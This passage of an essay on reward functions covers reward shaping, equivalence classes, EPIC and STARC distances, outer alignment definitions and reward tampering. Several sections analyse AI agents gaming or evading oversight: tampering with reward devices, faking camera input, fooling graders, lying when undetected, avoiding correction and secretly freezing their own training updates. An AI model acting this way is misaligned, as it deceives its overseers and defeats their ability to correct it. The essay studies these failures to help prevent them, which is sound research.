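| Return for going straight to the bay | 9 | 14.7 | 15 |
| Return for shuttling for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 6 |

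The potential-based bonus raises both returns by 6. It also gives the robot a small reward for waiting, but the return from waiting forever rises by the same 6, from 0 to 6.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, a designer can't be sure any other kind of addition will preserve the best policy. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version of the main result, from 1975, and note that the converse depends on an assumption about how states lead to one another.) A designer who does know the environment can use some other additions safely. In this building, a flat bonus of 1 leaves the best policy unchanged, because going straight to the bay returns 10.9 and shuttling returns about 5.3.

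### Three kinds of equivalence

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how far a reward function can change without affecting various things that depend on it, including the set of best policies and the ranking of trajectories. It leaves the ranking of policies to later work.

Suppose a courier robot chooses each day whether to stay in the garage, carry a cheap parcel that always arrives, or carry a valuable parcel over a mountain pass, with a 50% chance of losing it. The owner values a cheap delivery at 5, a valuable delivery at 11, and a lost parcel or a day in the garage at 0. Carrying the valuable parcel is therefore the best choice, because it is worth 5.5 on average.

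| Reward function | Same best policy? | Same ranking of policies? | Same ranking of trajectories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards doubled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 for delivering the valuable parcel, 11 for losing it | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5.2 for staying in the garage | Yes | No | No |
| 9 for delivering the valuable parcel | No | No | Yes |

Having the same best policy is a weak requirement. The reward for staying in the garage can be anything below 5.5, because the robot still does best on the pass. In general, a new reward function R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if there is some function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a:

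E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

The two sides must be equal exactly when a is a best action under R₁. Ψ(s) is then the highest return available from s under the new rewards. The best actions achieve this return, and the others can fall short of it by any amount. This is enough if training always finds the best policy and the environment never changes. But if snow closes the pass, a robot that gets 5.2 for staying in the garage will stay there, even though the owner would want it to carry the cheap parcel.

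Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other. These are potential shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for the different results of an action but keeps their average the same. For example, the reward function in the second row of the table gives the robot a reward for losing valuable parcels and nothing for delivering them, yet it ranks every policy as the owner does, because the two results are equally likely.

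This mistake shows up in the ranking of trajectories, since a lost parcel now scores higher than a delivered one. The mistake in the last row does not, because a valuable delivery still scores highest and a cheap one comes next. With a reward of 9, the pass is worth only 4.5 on average, so the robot carries the cheap parcel. Therefore, when chance is involved, neither ranking guarantees the other.

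A stronger requirement is that the reward function rank all gambles over trajectories as the owner does. Skalse and colleagues show that the designer can then change the rewards in only three ways: multiplying them all by a positive number, using potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and setting any rewards for steps that the agent can never reach. Only the doubled rewards meet this requirement. They would also still rank policies correctly if the pass became safer, because changing the odds only changes which gamble each policy produces.

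The swapped rewards would not. If 80 per cent of valuable parcels arrived, the pass would be worth 8.8 to the owner, but the swapped reward function would value it at 2.2, less than the cheap parcel. Other rewards that average 5.5 at even odds do worse still. A reward of −8 for arrival and 19 for loss comes to −2.6 at the new odds. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can produce any expected reward whatever for an action whose odds differ in the new environment. A reward function can thus rank every policy correctly in a simulator and be worthless outside it. (This result needs rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute.)

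### Distances between reward functions

Subtracting one reward function from another is the simplest way to compare them, but the size of the difference can be misleading. A reward of 1 for reaching a goal ranks behaviors the same way as a reward of 100, even though the two differ by 99. Changing the reward from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses the ranking, even though the difference is only 0.02.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores both scale and potential shaping. It first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

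C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the researcher chooses. If a designer adds potential shaping to R, the bracketed terms cancel it, so equivalent functions have the same standard form. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the two forms are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

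For the robot and the loading bay, the sample could give equal weight to all nine pairs of places. These include impossible moves, such as a jump from room A to the bay, which would earn two bonuses. The reward with the potential-based bonus is then at distance 0 from the original reward. With the flat bonus of 3, the correlation is about 0.98 and the distance is about 0.10, which seems small given that this bonus stops the robot from ever reaching the bay.

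Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on the regret, which is how much return the agent loses, by the true reward R, when it follows the best policy for the other reward function:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the rewards. K measures coverage, and is large if either best policy makes some transition much more often than it appears in the sample. In the example, K is at least 9 and the limit is more than 600, although the robot can't lose more than 9. To guarantee a loss below 1, the distance would have to be under about 0.00015. An EPIC distance of 0 guarantees no regret, but a distance that looks small may still be too large to give a useful guarantee.

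Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that take account of how the environment works. One version begins with this standard form:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the expected return from state s under a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and S′ is the state that the action actually leads to. The formula therefore gives how much better an action is than that policy's average, which removes shaping and redistribution. The next step divides the result by its overall size to remove scale, and the last step measures the distance.

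Under the original reward, advancing is better than a random choice by 0.65 in room A and 2.09 in room B. With the flat bonus, it is better by 1.27 in room A and 0.77 in room B, so most of the advantage now comes from leaving room A, which a shuttling robot does repeatedly. The distance is about 0.36 after halving it to match EPIC's scale from 0 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance d limits regret from both sides. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward R₁. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then:

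J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

U is a constant for the environment, and the part in brackets is the gap between the best and worst policies. There is also a constant L such that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least L times the same product. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The distance is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way.

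EPIC has no such lower limit because it is meant to apply to many environments at once. Gleave and colleagues point out that in a world where actions make no difference, every policy has the same return, so regret is 0 whichever reward function the agent uses. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance in one environment, and its guarantee holds only in that environment.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, and EPIC had one of 0.778. Distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated reaching task with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it at about 0.9, although the real distance is 0. Their estimate for the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.7. They attribute the error to noise that adds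 up instead of cancelling. Such estimates can show which of two reward functions is closer to the true one, but not whether either is close.

### Low error and high regret

Researchers usually judge a learned reward function by its average error on examples like those it was trained on. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, reports that such a function can have low error on its training data and still lead to high regret.

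Suppose a delivery robot can go by the street, which is worth 1, or take a short cut across a motorway, which is worth −10. In the data, 999 trips in 1,000 go by the street. The learned reward is correct for the street but gives the short cut 2. Its average error on the data is only 0.001 × 12 = 0.012, but a robot that maximises it takes the short cut every time, for a regret of 11.

The average error weights each trip by how often it appears in the data, but regret is limited by the learned reward's errors on just two policies, the truly best one and the one the robot chooses. Regret can't exceed the sum of those errors, which here are 0 and 12. The error of 12 hardly affects the average because it occurs on only one trip in 1,000. If the data included the short cut only once in 100,000 trips, the average error would fall to 0.00012, but the regret would still be 11.

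Low error can still guarantee low regret if the coverage is known. For the robot to choose the short cut, the learned reward must close a gap of 11 between the two routes. If one trip in 1,000 takes the short cut, closing the gap requires an average error of at least 0.011, so any lower error guarantees the right choice. If one trip in 100,000 takes it, the threshold is 0.00011.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to exploit this weakness. It matches the true reward in a maze except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on random movements. Training on Mirage gave an average return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.19 for training on the true reward. Another reward function, learned from labelled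 examples, had a larger distance, 0.036, but training on it gave a return of −5.47. When the sample mixed random movements with an expert's, the distance to Mirage rose to 0.397, because some of the mixed paths went around the wall and then away from the goal.

Extra data help only if they cover the right states. In a simulation in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), labels drawn from the original model's behaviour covered a bad state one time in 100. After 64 such labels, regret was still 3.39 in one setting, almost the same as without them. The same number of labels from an alternative method, envelope sampling, reduced regret to 0. With only 16 labels, envelope sampling gave no improvement in the hardest version of the task.

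A better learning method cannot always make up for an imperfect model of the reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound on regret that applies even if the learner knows in advance how large the approximation error may be. The bound concerns the hardest case in a family; in an easy case, a learner that always picks the first option is optimal. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that when people's preferences between options are very clear, regret shrinks roughly with the square of the error, so a tenth of the error gives about a hundredth of the regret. But that error covers every available action, so a mistake about the short cut would count however rare the short cut is.

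### A definite tolerance

The STARC inequality suggests a precise meaning for "captures it well enough". In a given environment, a reward function captures what someone wants to within 5 per cent if switching to a policy that it ranks at least as high never lowers the person's return by more than 5 per cent of the difference in return between their best and worst policies. This percentage is meaningful even though individual rewards aren't, because reward functions that put policies in the same order can differ in the scale and starting point of their returns, but both cancel when one difference in return is divided by another.

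This standard is demanding because it covers every change of policy. The flat bonus of 1 doesn't change the robot's best policy, so a robot that finds that policy loses nothing. But a robot might dawdle in room A and reach the bay so late that its original return is only 4.3. With the bonus, its return is about 5.2, and shuttling forever returns slightly more. If training moves it from dawdling to shuttling, its original return falls to 0, a loss of about 48 per cent of the gap. The bonus is therefore a poor choice for a robot that improves step by step and may stop early. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one could allow more permissive distances.

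A designer who calls a reward function good enough has to specify the environment, the policies that training might reach and the acceptable loss. If no reward function expresses a want exactly, as with wanting only one of two bells to be rung, there is no true reward to measure the loss from. The person with that want would first have to decide how much worse it is to ring both bells than to ring neither.

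## Whether a reward function that captures a want must be safe to maximise

A reward function can rank every legal way of playing tic-tac-toe as its designer does and still give its highest return to a policy that doesn't play, if the agent can change the computer memory that holds the score. Some researchers would say that such a function never captured what the designer wanted, because a reward function that captures a want must be safe to maximise, meaning that the designer would accept every optimal policy, whatever the agent can do.

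A function that ranks all the available policies as the designer does will normally pass this test, because its best policies are the designer's favourites. But a function can pass without matching the ranking. The reward function that gave the robot 1 for ringing at the front door and −1 for ringing at the back passed because the robot's owner liked an optimal policy, even though the function ranked another acceptable policy last. The test also depends on which policies are available. Kumar and Turner could disagree about the tic-tac-toe reward function even if they agreed about every game, because Turner counted policies that leave the game.

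### Hubinger's definition

The paper that introduced mesa-objectives described outer alignment as aligning the loss function with the programmers' intended goal. Hubinger, who co-wrote it, later defined a loss function as outer aligned only if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. Turner quoted this later definition in the tic-tac-toe exchange.

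In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (November 2020), he revised this to say that every optimal model must be "intent aligned". He calls an agent impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. An agent is intent aligned if the policy that best achieves the objective revealed by its behaviour is impact aligned. An intent aligned agent can still make mistakes, such as booking the wrong train because it read an old timetable.

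A reward function can meet this definition without capturing much of what anyone wants. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in its charging dock, in a building where nobody will ever move it. Every optimal policy stays in the dock and harms no one, but the owner gets no parcels. So being safe to maximise is not enough for a reward function to capture a want, though it might still be necessary.

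Hubinger has since moved away from the maximisation test. Turner reports that Hubinger privately gave him a definition in which the aim is a model that has the goal the reward function describes. If the function rewards collecting gold coins, the model should care about gold coins. Hubinger has also written that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to presume that an aligned model would be built by finding an aligned loss function and then training a model to optimise it.

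### Data that depend on the policy

For a digit classifier, "unlimited data" has a fairly clear meaning. Hubinger explains that the model must have the lowest possible loss on every image it ever encounters, including those after training.

In reinforcement learning, the agent's own choices determine what data it gets. Turner's example is someone who likes sweets and swears never to see a dentist, and so never collects reward data from a dentist's office. Someone with the opposite habits will never collect data about sweets. One could require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, but Turner doesn't know what that would mean in reality. Some actions can't be undone. For example, a robot that falls down a lift shaft can't go back and explore the other corridors. The agent also can't observe everything, and the definition doesn't specify how much of the infinite data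 should come from each situation.

Hubinger admits that reinforcement learning is "a bit tricky" here. He suggests asking instead whether the model follows the optimal policy for the environment it actually experiences. This resolves the dentist example, because the environment determines what a visit would lead to whether or not anyone goes. But somebody must then specify the environment and the reward in every part of it. Hubinger conceded in the discussion that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept when it isn't.

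The tic-tac-toe reward has this problem. The rules of the game don't assign a number to the case where the camera is looking at a photograph of a won game. A designer could extend the function to cover that case using the marks on the real board, which would give 0, or the number in the computer's memory, which would give 1. Turner's main argument against outer alignment assumes the second extension.

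### Raising the number directly

In an appendix to *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner argues that no reward from a physical device can be safe to maximise. Even if the device reliably puts out high numbers when the AI does what its designers want, an agent that can reach the device can get a higher number by changing the output. Maximising the output therefore leads to tampering, or to something else nobody wanted that raises the number even further.

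A designer might make the device penalise tampering. Turner replies that the penalties last only until the agent controls the device, and a long future outweighs them. Suppose honest work earns 1 a step for ever. With γ = 0.99, this returns 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Tampering costs 100 a step for ten steps, after which the device puts out 1,000 a step. Since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.9044, tampering returns:

−100 × (1 − 0.9044)/0.01 + 1,000 × 0.9044/0.01 ≈ −956 + 90,440 ≈ 89,500

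The penalty would have to be about 9,450 a step to remove the gain from tampering. If the device's numbers range from −1,000 to 1,000, no penalty that lasts only ten steps is large enough.

The conclusion changes if the example changes in any of the following ways.

| Change to the example | Return from honest work | Return from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 89,500 |
| γ is 0.5 | 2 | −198 |
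| The device can't put out more than 1 | 100 | −866 |
| The penalty is 1,000 a step and lasts 69 steps | 100 | −33 |
| One attempt in 100 succeeds, and the reward stays at 0 after a failure | 100 | −52 |

Turner's argument therefore holds only if the agent can reach the device, gives enough weight to the distant future, and has a good enough chance of success before the penalties mount up. Honest work must also earn less than the device can output. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues are more cautious than Turner in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), writing that an agent which maximises its observed reward "may" have a reason to tamper with its reward function. They note an exception for functions that already give the highest reward in every state. The table's case where the device can't output more than 1 is less extreme, since only honest work has to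 earn the maximum.

The tic-tac-toe reward is 0 on most turns, so an agent could get much more reward than honest play gives it. In other cases the difference is enormous. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, has a gridworld with a special tile. An agent that visits the tile can replace all its rewards with the largest number feasible in the programming language, about 10¹⁶. Capping the reward would help, but only if the agent can't raise the cap.

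However carefully designers choose the rewards for honest behaviour, this problem remains. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that designers can give negative reward before an agent replaces its reward function, but can't control the reward afterwards. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which an agent manipulates the measurement of its reward, from exploiting a badly specified reward function. Better specification can fix such exploitation, but preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent can't control its reward signal. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the signal would work indefinitely against increasingly capable agents.

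Turner has shown that, under these conditions, the number a physical device produces is not safe to maximise. But people who say a reward function captures what they want may not be talking about that number.

### Objectives about the world

The obvious reply is to define the objective over what happens in the world instead of over the signal. AIXI is an idealised planner that Turner accepts is a reward maximiser. The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes it as trying to raise some bars on a screen by any available means, even if the bars aren't connected to anything else. The post proposes a utility function that assigns values to patterns in the environment, so that the agent uses the screen only to learn about them. In tic-tac-toe, such a function would give 1 when there are three X's in a row on the real board. The agent would gain nothing by changing the computer's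 memory, because that doesn't put any X's on the board.

Daniel Dewey made a proposal of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011), after arguing that maximising expected rewards doesn't match human goals. His agent applies a utility function to its history of observations and actions. Demski and Scott Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that one can try many ways to stop an advanced reinforcement learner from wireheading and find it working against each one, but that with Dewey's kind of agent "the problem vanishes".

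Everitt and colleagues show how this works on a small grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. Two other tiles switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

A standard agent maximises whatever reward it will receive, so its best policy is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it then receives 3 a step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Everitt and colleagues change what the agent adds up. Let Θₜ be the settings of the reward function at time t, and let k be the time at which the agent is making its plan. The standard agent maximises the first of these sums, and the redesigned agent maximises the second:

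Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)  becomes  Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The redesigned agent judges every future state Sₜ by the reward function it has now. Switching the settings later would not raise its score, so the agent no longer has that reason to tamper.

But the agent may then try to protect a mistaken function. If it foresees that its later self will act on a corrected function, its best policy is to avoid the user and gather rocks. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the agent plan as if its current function will control all its future actions. This agent doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so the user corrects its function and it gathers diamonds. The guarantee also assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, for example, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

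A reward function about diamonds still needs a source of information about them. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its camera's view, and a reward function that counts the diamonds in the image will reward it for the fakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function over whole histories can avoid this problem by rewarding the agent only for as long as it follows that policy. On this grid, the policy is to go up, go right and stop. They concede that a designer who knew this policy would find it easier to program it directly.

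Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes a more practical approach by defining the utility function on the agent's learned model of its environment. An agent that remembers taping a picture of a diamond to the lens doesn't believe there is a diamond there, so a reward function based on its beliefs wouldn't reward it for the picture. But if the function misinterprets certain beliefs, the agent can seek out those beliefs.

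These designs also require access to the function itself. *Embedded Agency* notes that Dewey's agents can learn an approximation of their utility function over time, but that designers can't treat the function as a black box. An agent that only receives a stream of numbers may not be able to tell whether they stand for something in the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent whose operators type in its rewards. The agent's experience fits both a model in which reward is whatever arrives from the keyboard and one in which reward is how satisfied the operators are.

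Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 per step under both models, while seizing the keyboard earns 1,000 under the first and 0 under the second. An agent that averages over the two will prefer to seize the keyboard if it gives the first model a probability of more than 0.1 per cent. It may also want to try seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. The paper's alternative is an agent that judges each policy by the worst model it still considers plausible. This agent values seizing the keyboard at 0 and honest work at 1, but only if it is pessimistic enough to keep considering the second model. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead treats the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, which the agent tries to maximise.

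The reply succeeds against Turner's impossibility argument, but it changes what has to be safe to maximise from the number a machine computes to a mathematical function of the world's states. That is a reasonable interpretation of Kumar's claim about tic-tac-toe, and earlier results about ranking policies use functions of this type. However, the reply doesn't show that any particular function is safe. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking more of it. An agent whose utility function is to give people what they want could have a reason to hand out the drug, because their wants would then be easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues likewise say that preventing tampering leaves open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

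### Gaps the agent cannot predict

Another reply is that an imperfect reward function may be enough. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, who had led language model alignment at OpenAI, described a strategy that starts with an objective that captures what humans want, ideally exactly but at least "well enough to be getting on with". When Turner quoted the interview in a draft of his essay, Christiano responded that the match doesn't have to be exact. For example, it would be enough for reward and human utility to correlate so closely on the states the agent can reach that the agent can't predict where they differ.

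If the agent expects each policy's return to equal its value to the human, then the policy with the highest expected return is also the one the agent expects to be most valuable to the human. The grader can make mistakes as long as the agent can't exploit them.

Suppose tidying a room properly is worth 10 to its owner and earns an agent a reward of 10. Pushing the mess under the rug is worth 2 to the owner. It earns 2 if the owner looks under the rug and 11 if the owner doesn't, because it is faster than tidying. The owner looks on one day in five. An agent that knows only this frequency expects 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 2 = 9.2 from hiding the mess, which is less than 10, so it tidies properly. An agent that works out that the owner looks only on Fridays will hide the mess on the other four days.

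Taken literally, Christiano's requirement is stricter than it needs to be. Predictable gaps between what an action earns and what it is worth matter only if they change which policy comes out best. The first agent can predict that hiding the mess earns 7.2 more than it is worth, but that gap is too small to change the agent's choice. The second agent has the same reward function but can predict a gap of 9 on most days, which is enough to change which policy comes out best.

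Whether a reward function captures a want therefore depends on what the agent knows and can do. A tic-tac-toe program that can only name a square cannot reach the memory holding its score, so its reward function can pass even though the reward comes from a physical device. This avoids the conclusion, which Turner found absurd, that nobody has solved alignment for tic-tac-toe. But an agent that can reach the memory and understands what it does can predict a very large gap, so the same function might stop capturing what the designer wants as the agent becomes more capable. Everitt and colleagues wanted guarantees that would hold however capable the agent became.

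A usable definition may have to depend somewhat on circumstances. *Prediction Can Be Outer Aligned at Optimum* rejects a definition of optimal performance for the related reason that predictors could be outer aligned under it only with data that nobody can get.

In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Christiano considers a setting in which no single decision matters much. Developers can then train a model on the decisions that arise, without anticipating every difficult one. When circumstances change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it. If each bad decision does at most 1 unit of harm and it takes 50 of them to correct the model, the total harm is at most 50 units. This approach avoids the need for unlimited data, but it doesn't cover an agent that seizes control of its reward, since that one decision could prevent any later correction.

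Under Christiano's requirement, the reward must still be a good guide when an agent tries hard to increase it. But only the policies that a particular agent can find and carry out need to be acceptable, not every policy that is optimal under the function.

### Whether anyone needs such an objective

Turner thinks it is a mistake to search for an objective that is safe to maximise. He calls such an objective robust grading, because it has to give the right grade to every plan a capable agent might come up with. He is 95 per cent confident that any objective meant to do this will give some plans high scores for reasons unrelated to what its designers meant to measure. There are too many possible plans, and a superintelligent agent would be looking for the errors.

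Turner would avoid the problem by not building agents that care about their scores. A designer who wants diamonds might train an AI to maximise a grader's estimate of how many diamonds each plan will produce. Turner compares this to making a superintelligence that cares only about toasters, and then arranging the world so that it can make toasters only by making diamonds. He would rather train the AI to care about diamonds.

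His most concrete case is an AI that learns to find a gold coin at the end of each maze. The trainer watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the AI touches the coin. An AI could fool the trainer by covering the glass with a video display and touching a silver coin instead, so this reward is not safe to maximise. But suppose training produces an AI that goes to gold coins whenever it believes some are nearby. This AI has no interest in the button, and it doesn't matter that an AI could fool the trainer.

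Turner also uses people as an example. In a case reported in 1986, a woman with an electrode in her brain for chronic pain found that stimulation from it was erotic. She spent whole days pressing the button that activated it, neglecting her family and her hygiene. Human reward circuitry is therefore not safe to maximise either, yet people still come to care about their families. This shows that values people endorse can develop without a robust objective, though the same may not happen in an AI, which may learn differently. Turner gives the comparison only limited weight.

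He also cites researchers' repeated failure to find an objective that is safe to maximise, even for making diamonds, or for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Because these goals are much simpler than human values, he takes the failures as weak evidence that researchers have framed the problem badly. The failures could also mean that alignment is hard.

The case for robust grading is strongest for agents that actually search for plans with high scores, such as AIXI or the agent Everitt and colleagues describe, which evaluates the future with its current reward function. An error at the top of the ranking determines what these agents do, however well the function ranks everything else. Turner agrees, and concludes that nobody should build them. But designers may not have a choice. An imagined opponent in Turner's essay argues that capable agents will end up maximising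 some utility function. Turner expects this to be a useful description only late in an agent's development. If agents do end up this way, somebody still has to know which utility functions are acceptable, even if reward isn't one of them.

An error in the reward can also matter regardless of what the agent wants, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including an exploit the agent finds by accident. Suppose honest episodes earn 1, and in one episode in 10,000 the agent finds an exploit that earns 1,000. The average return is about 1.1. If the program subtracts this baseline, as in the policy-gradient method described earlier, an honest episode counts as −0.1 and an exploit as +998.9. Training then makes the exploit more likely and honest work less likely, even if the agent has no concept of reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted in 2016 that agents had already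 discovered and exploited bugs that let them win video games.

The dispute is partly about how many situations the reward has to get right. Daniel Ziegler, another alignment researcher, told Turner that he wants to be able to grade every possible training situation that the AI can understand. Turner thinks the early and middle parts of training matter much more, because a superintelligent AI could secretly stop all further updates by setting its learning rate to zero, or set the loss itself, and by then the reward would make no difference. In a dialogue that Turner wrote, and that Hubinger accepted as a fair account of his views, Hubinger grants that the gold-coin reward doesn't strictly have to be impossible to fool. But he expects developers to need more reward data to rule out an AI that also likes silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

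The best argument against Turner is that an AI may become able to fool its graders well before it can block its own updates, and until then every success will strengthen the behaviour that fooled them. Turner is probably right that developers don't need a reward that is correct for every conceivable policy, but they do need one that is hard to exploit by any method the AI is likely to find while training can still change it. The range of such methods grows as the AI becomes more capable.

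## What training on a correct reward function produces

An agent in training gets rewards only for what it does, so a designer may care less about the best conceivable policy than about whether the agent deserved each reward. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who defended the word "represents" against Turner, had a standard like this in mind. A reward function based on outward behaviour meets it if it gives reward exactly to the extent that the behaviour is what the designer intended. For example, a kitchen robot's reward function would meet it if the robot got 1 for every cup it washed and nothing for cups it hid in a cupboard.

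This standard is weaker than Hubinger's definition, under which every optimal model must be aligned. The robot might learn to seek running water instead of clean cups. Running water and clean cups occur together at the sink, so the rewards are the same, but a robot that seeks running water may leave the taps on all night. Byrnes counted this as a separate kind of failure and thought that rewarding different outward behaviour would make the problem worse.

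Turner's alternative, "bad action rewarded", is more informative about a single mistake. For failures like the robot's, he suggested saying that training had reinforced undesired thinking when the agent did something that looked good. But another commenter pointed out that knowing whether bad behaviour generally gets a high loss is also useful. If it does, training will tend to correct it, and developers can concentrate on cases where training works poorly or a disaster happens before the correction. Turner could also express this by saying that training rewarded no bad actions, so "represents the designer's intention" is at most a convenient shorthand.

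Byrnes's standard is also hard to meet. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls rewards that depend only on outward actions and the state of the world "behaviorist", and argues that punishing an agent for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. Suppose an honest answer earns 1, an undetected lie earns 3, and a detected lie earns −10. If the checkers catch one lie in five, lying earns 0.4 on average, less than honesty. If they catch one in ten, it earns 1.7, more than honesty. This function fails Byrnes's standard because it gives undetected lies the wrong reward, and the designer has no record of these failures.

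### Stating a task and teaching it

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook advises designers to use reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that the textbook departs from this advice when it gives one of its agents a bonus for exploring. The bonus helps the agent learn but doesn't describe the task.

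Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* gives the example of training a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may first give the dog a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, but a dog that never stands up can't earn a treat for standing, and one that often lifts its paws will eventually get closer to standing.

The early treats are mistakes by Byrnes's standard, since they reward something other than what the trainer ultimately wants. Yet the dog learns faster with them, so departing from the standard doesn't always do harm. Byrnes could reply that the trainer does intend the dog to lift its paws at that stage, in which case the treats are a step in a lesson plan. Potential-based shaping can sometimes speed up learning without changing how the rewards rank policies, but a treat for lifting paws doesn't have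 the required form unless the dog is also penalized for lowering them.

In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated the two jobs, in work on where rewards come from. The designer has a measure of performance, M, which scores a whole run. The agent learns from a reward function r, which may be different. Booth and colleagues write the best reward function for a given learning set-up D as:

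r\* = argmax over r of E[M(τ)], where τ is a run of the policy that D learns from r

The set-up includes the algorithm, its settings and the environment. The formula selects whichever reward function produces the agent that scores highest on M, even if nobody would accept that function as a description of the task.

Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis called the search for this function the optimal reward problem and studied it for limited agents, such as those that can plan only a few steps ahead. They found that a limited agent can score higher on the designer's measure, M, if it pursues a different reward. An agent that always found the best policy would gain nothing from a different reward, because pursuing M would already give it the highest possible score.

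This can happen with the robot that has to get from room A through room B to the loading bay. The designer judges it by the original reward of 10 for reaching the bay, with γ = 0.9. The alternative reward adds the flat bonus of 3 for every move towards the bay, which makes shuttling between the rooms the best policy. Suppose the robot chooses each move by looking a fixed number of steps ahead.

| How far ahead the robot looks | Original return if it uses the original reward | Original return if it uses the flat bonus |
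|---|---|---|
| One step | About 8.2 | 9 |
| Three steps | 9 | 0 |
| Without limit | 9 | 0 |

With the original reward, the robot that looks one step ahead scores advancing and waiting equally in room A. If it tosses a coin each time, it reaches the bay late and averages about 8.2. The bonus gives it a reason to advance, so it goes straight there. The robot that looks three steps ahead does worse with the bonus. In room B, it can enter the bay now for 13, or leave, come back and then enter for 0 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 13 = 13.23. It leaves, makes the same calculation when it next reaches room B, and so never enters the bay.

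The flat bonus therefore describes the task poorly, though it trains the most short-sighted robot well. The training stops working well when the robot improves, so anyone who claims that a reward function works has to specify the learner.

### How experts design rewards

Booth and colleagues measured how much the choice of learner matters, using a small grid that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

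A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The plainest gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Singh, Lewis and Barto had got the best performance in their version from a different one:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 |
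| Neither | 0.5 |

Read as a list of preferences, this says that a well-fed agent is better off thirsty, which is no part of the task.

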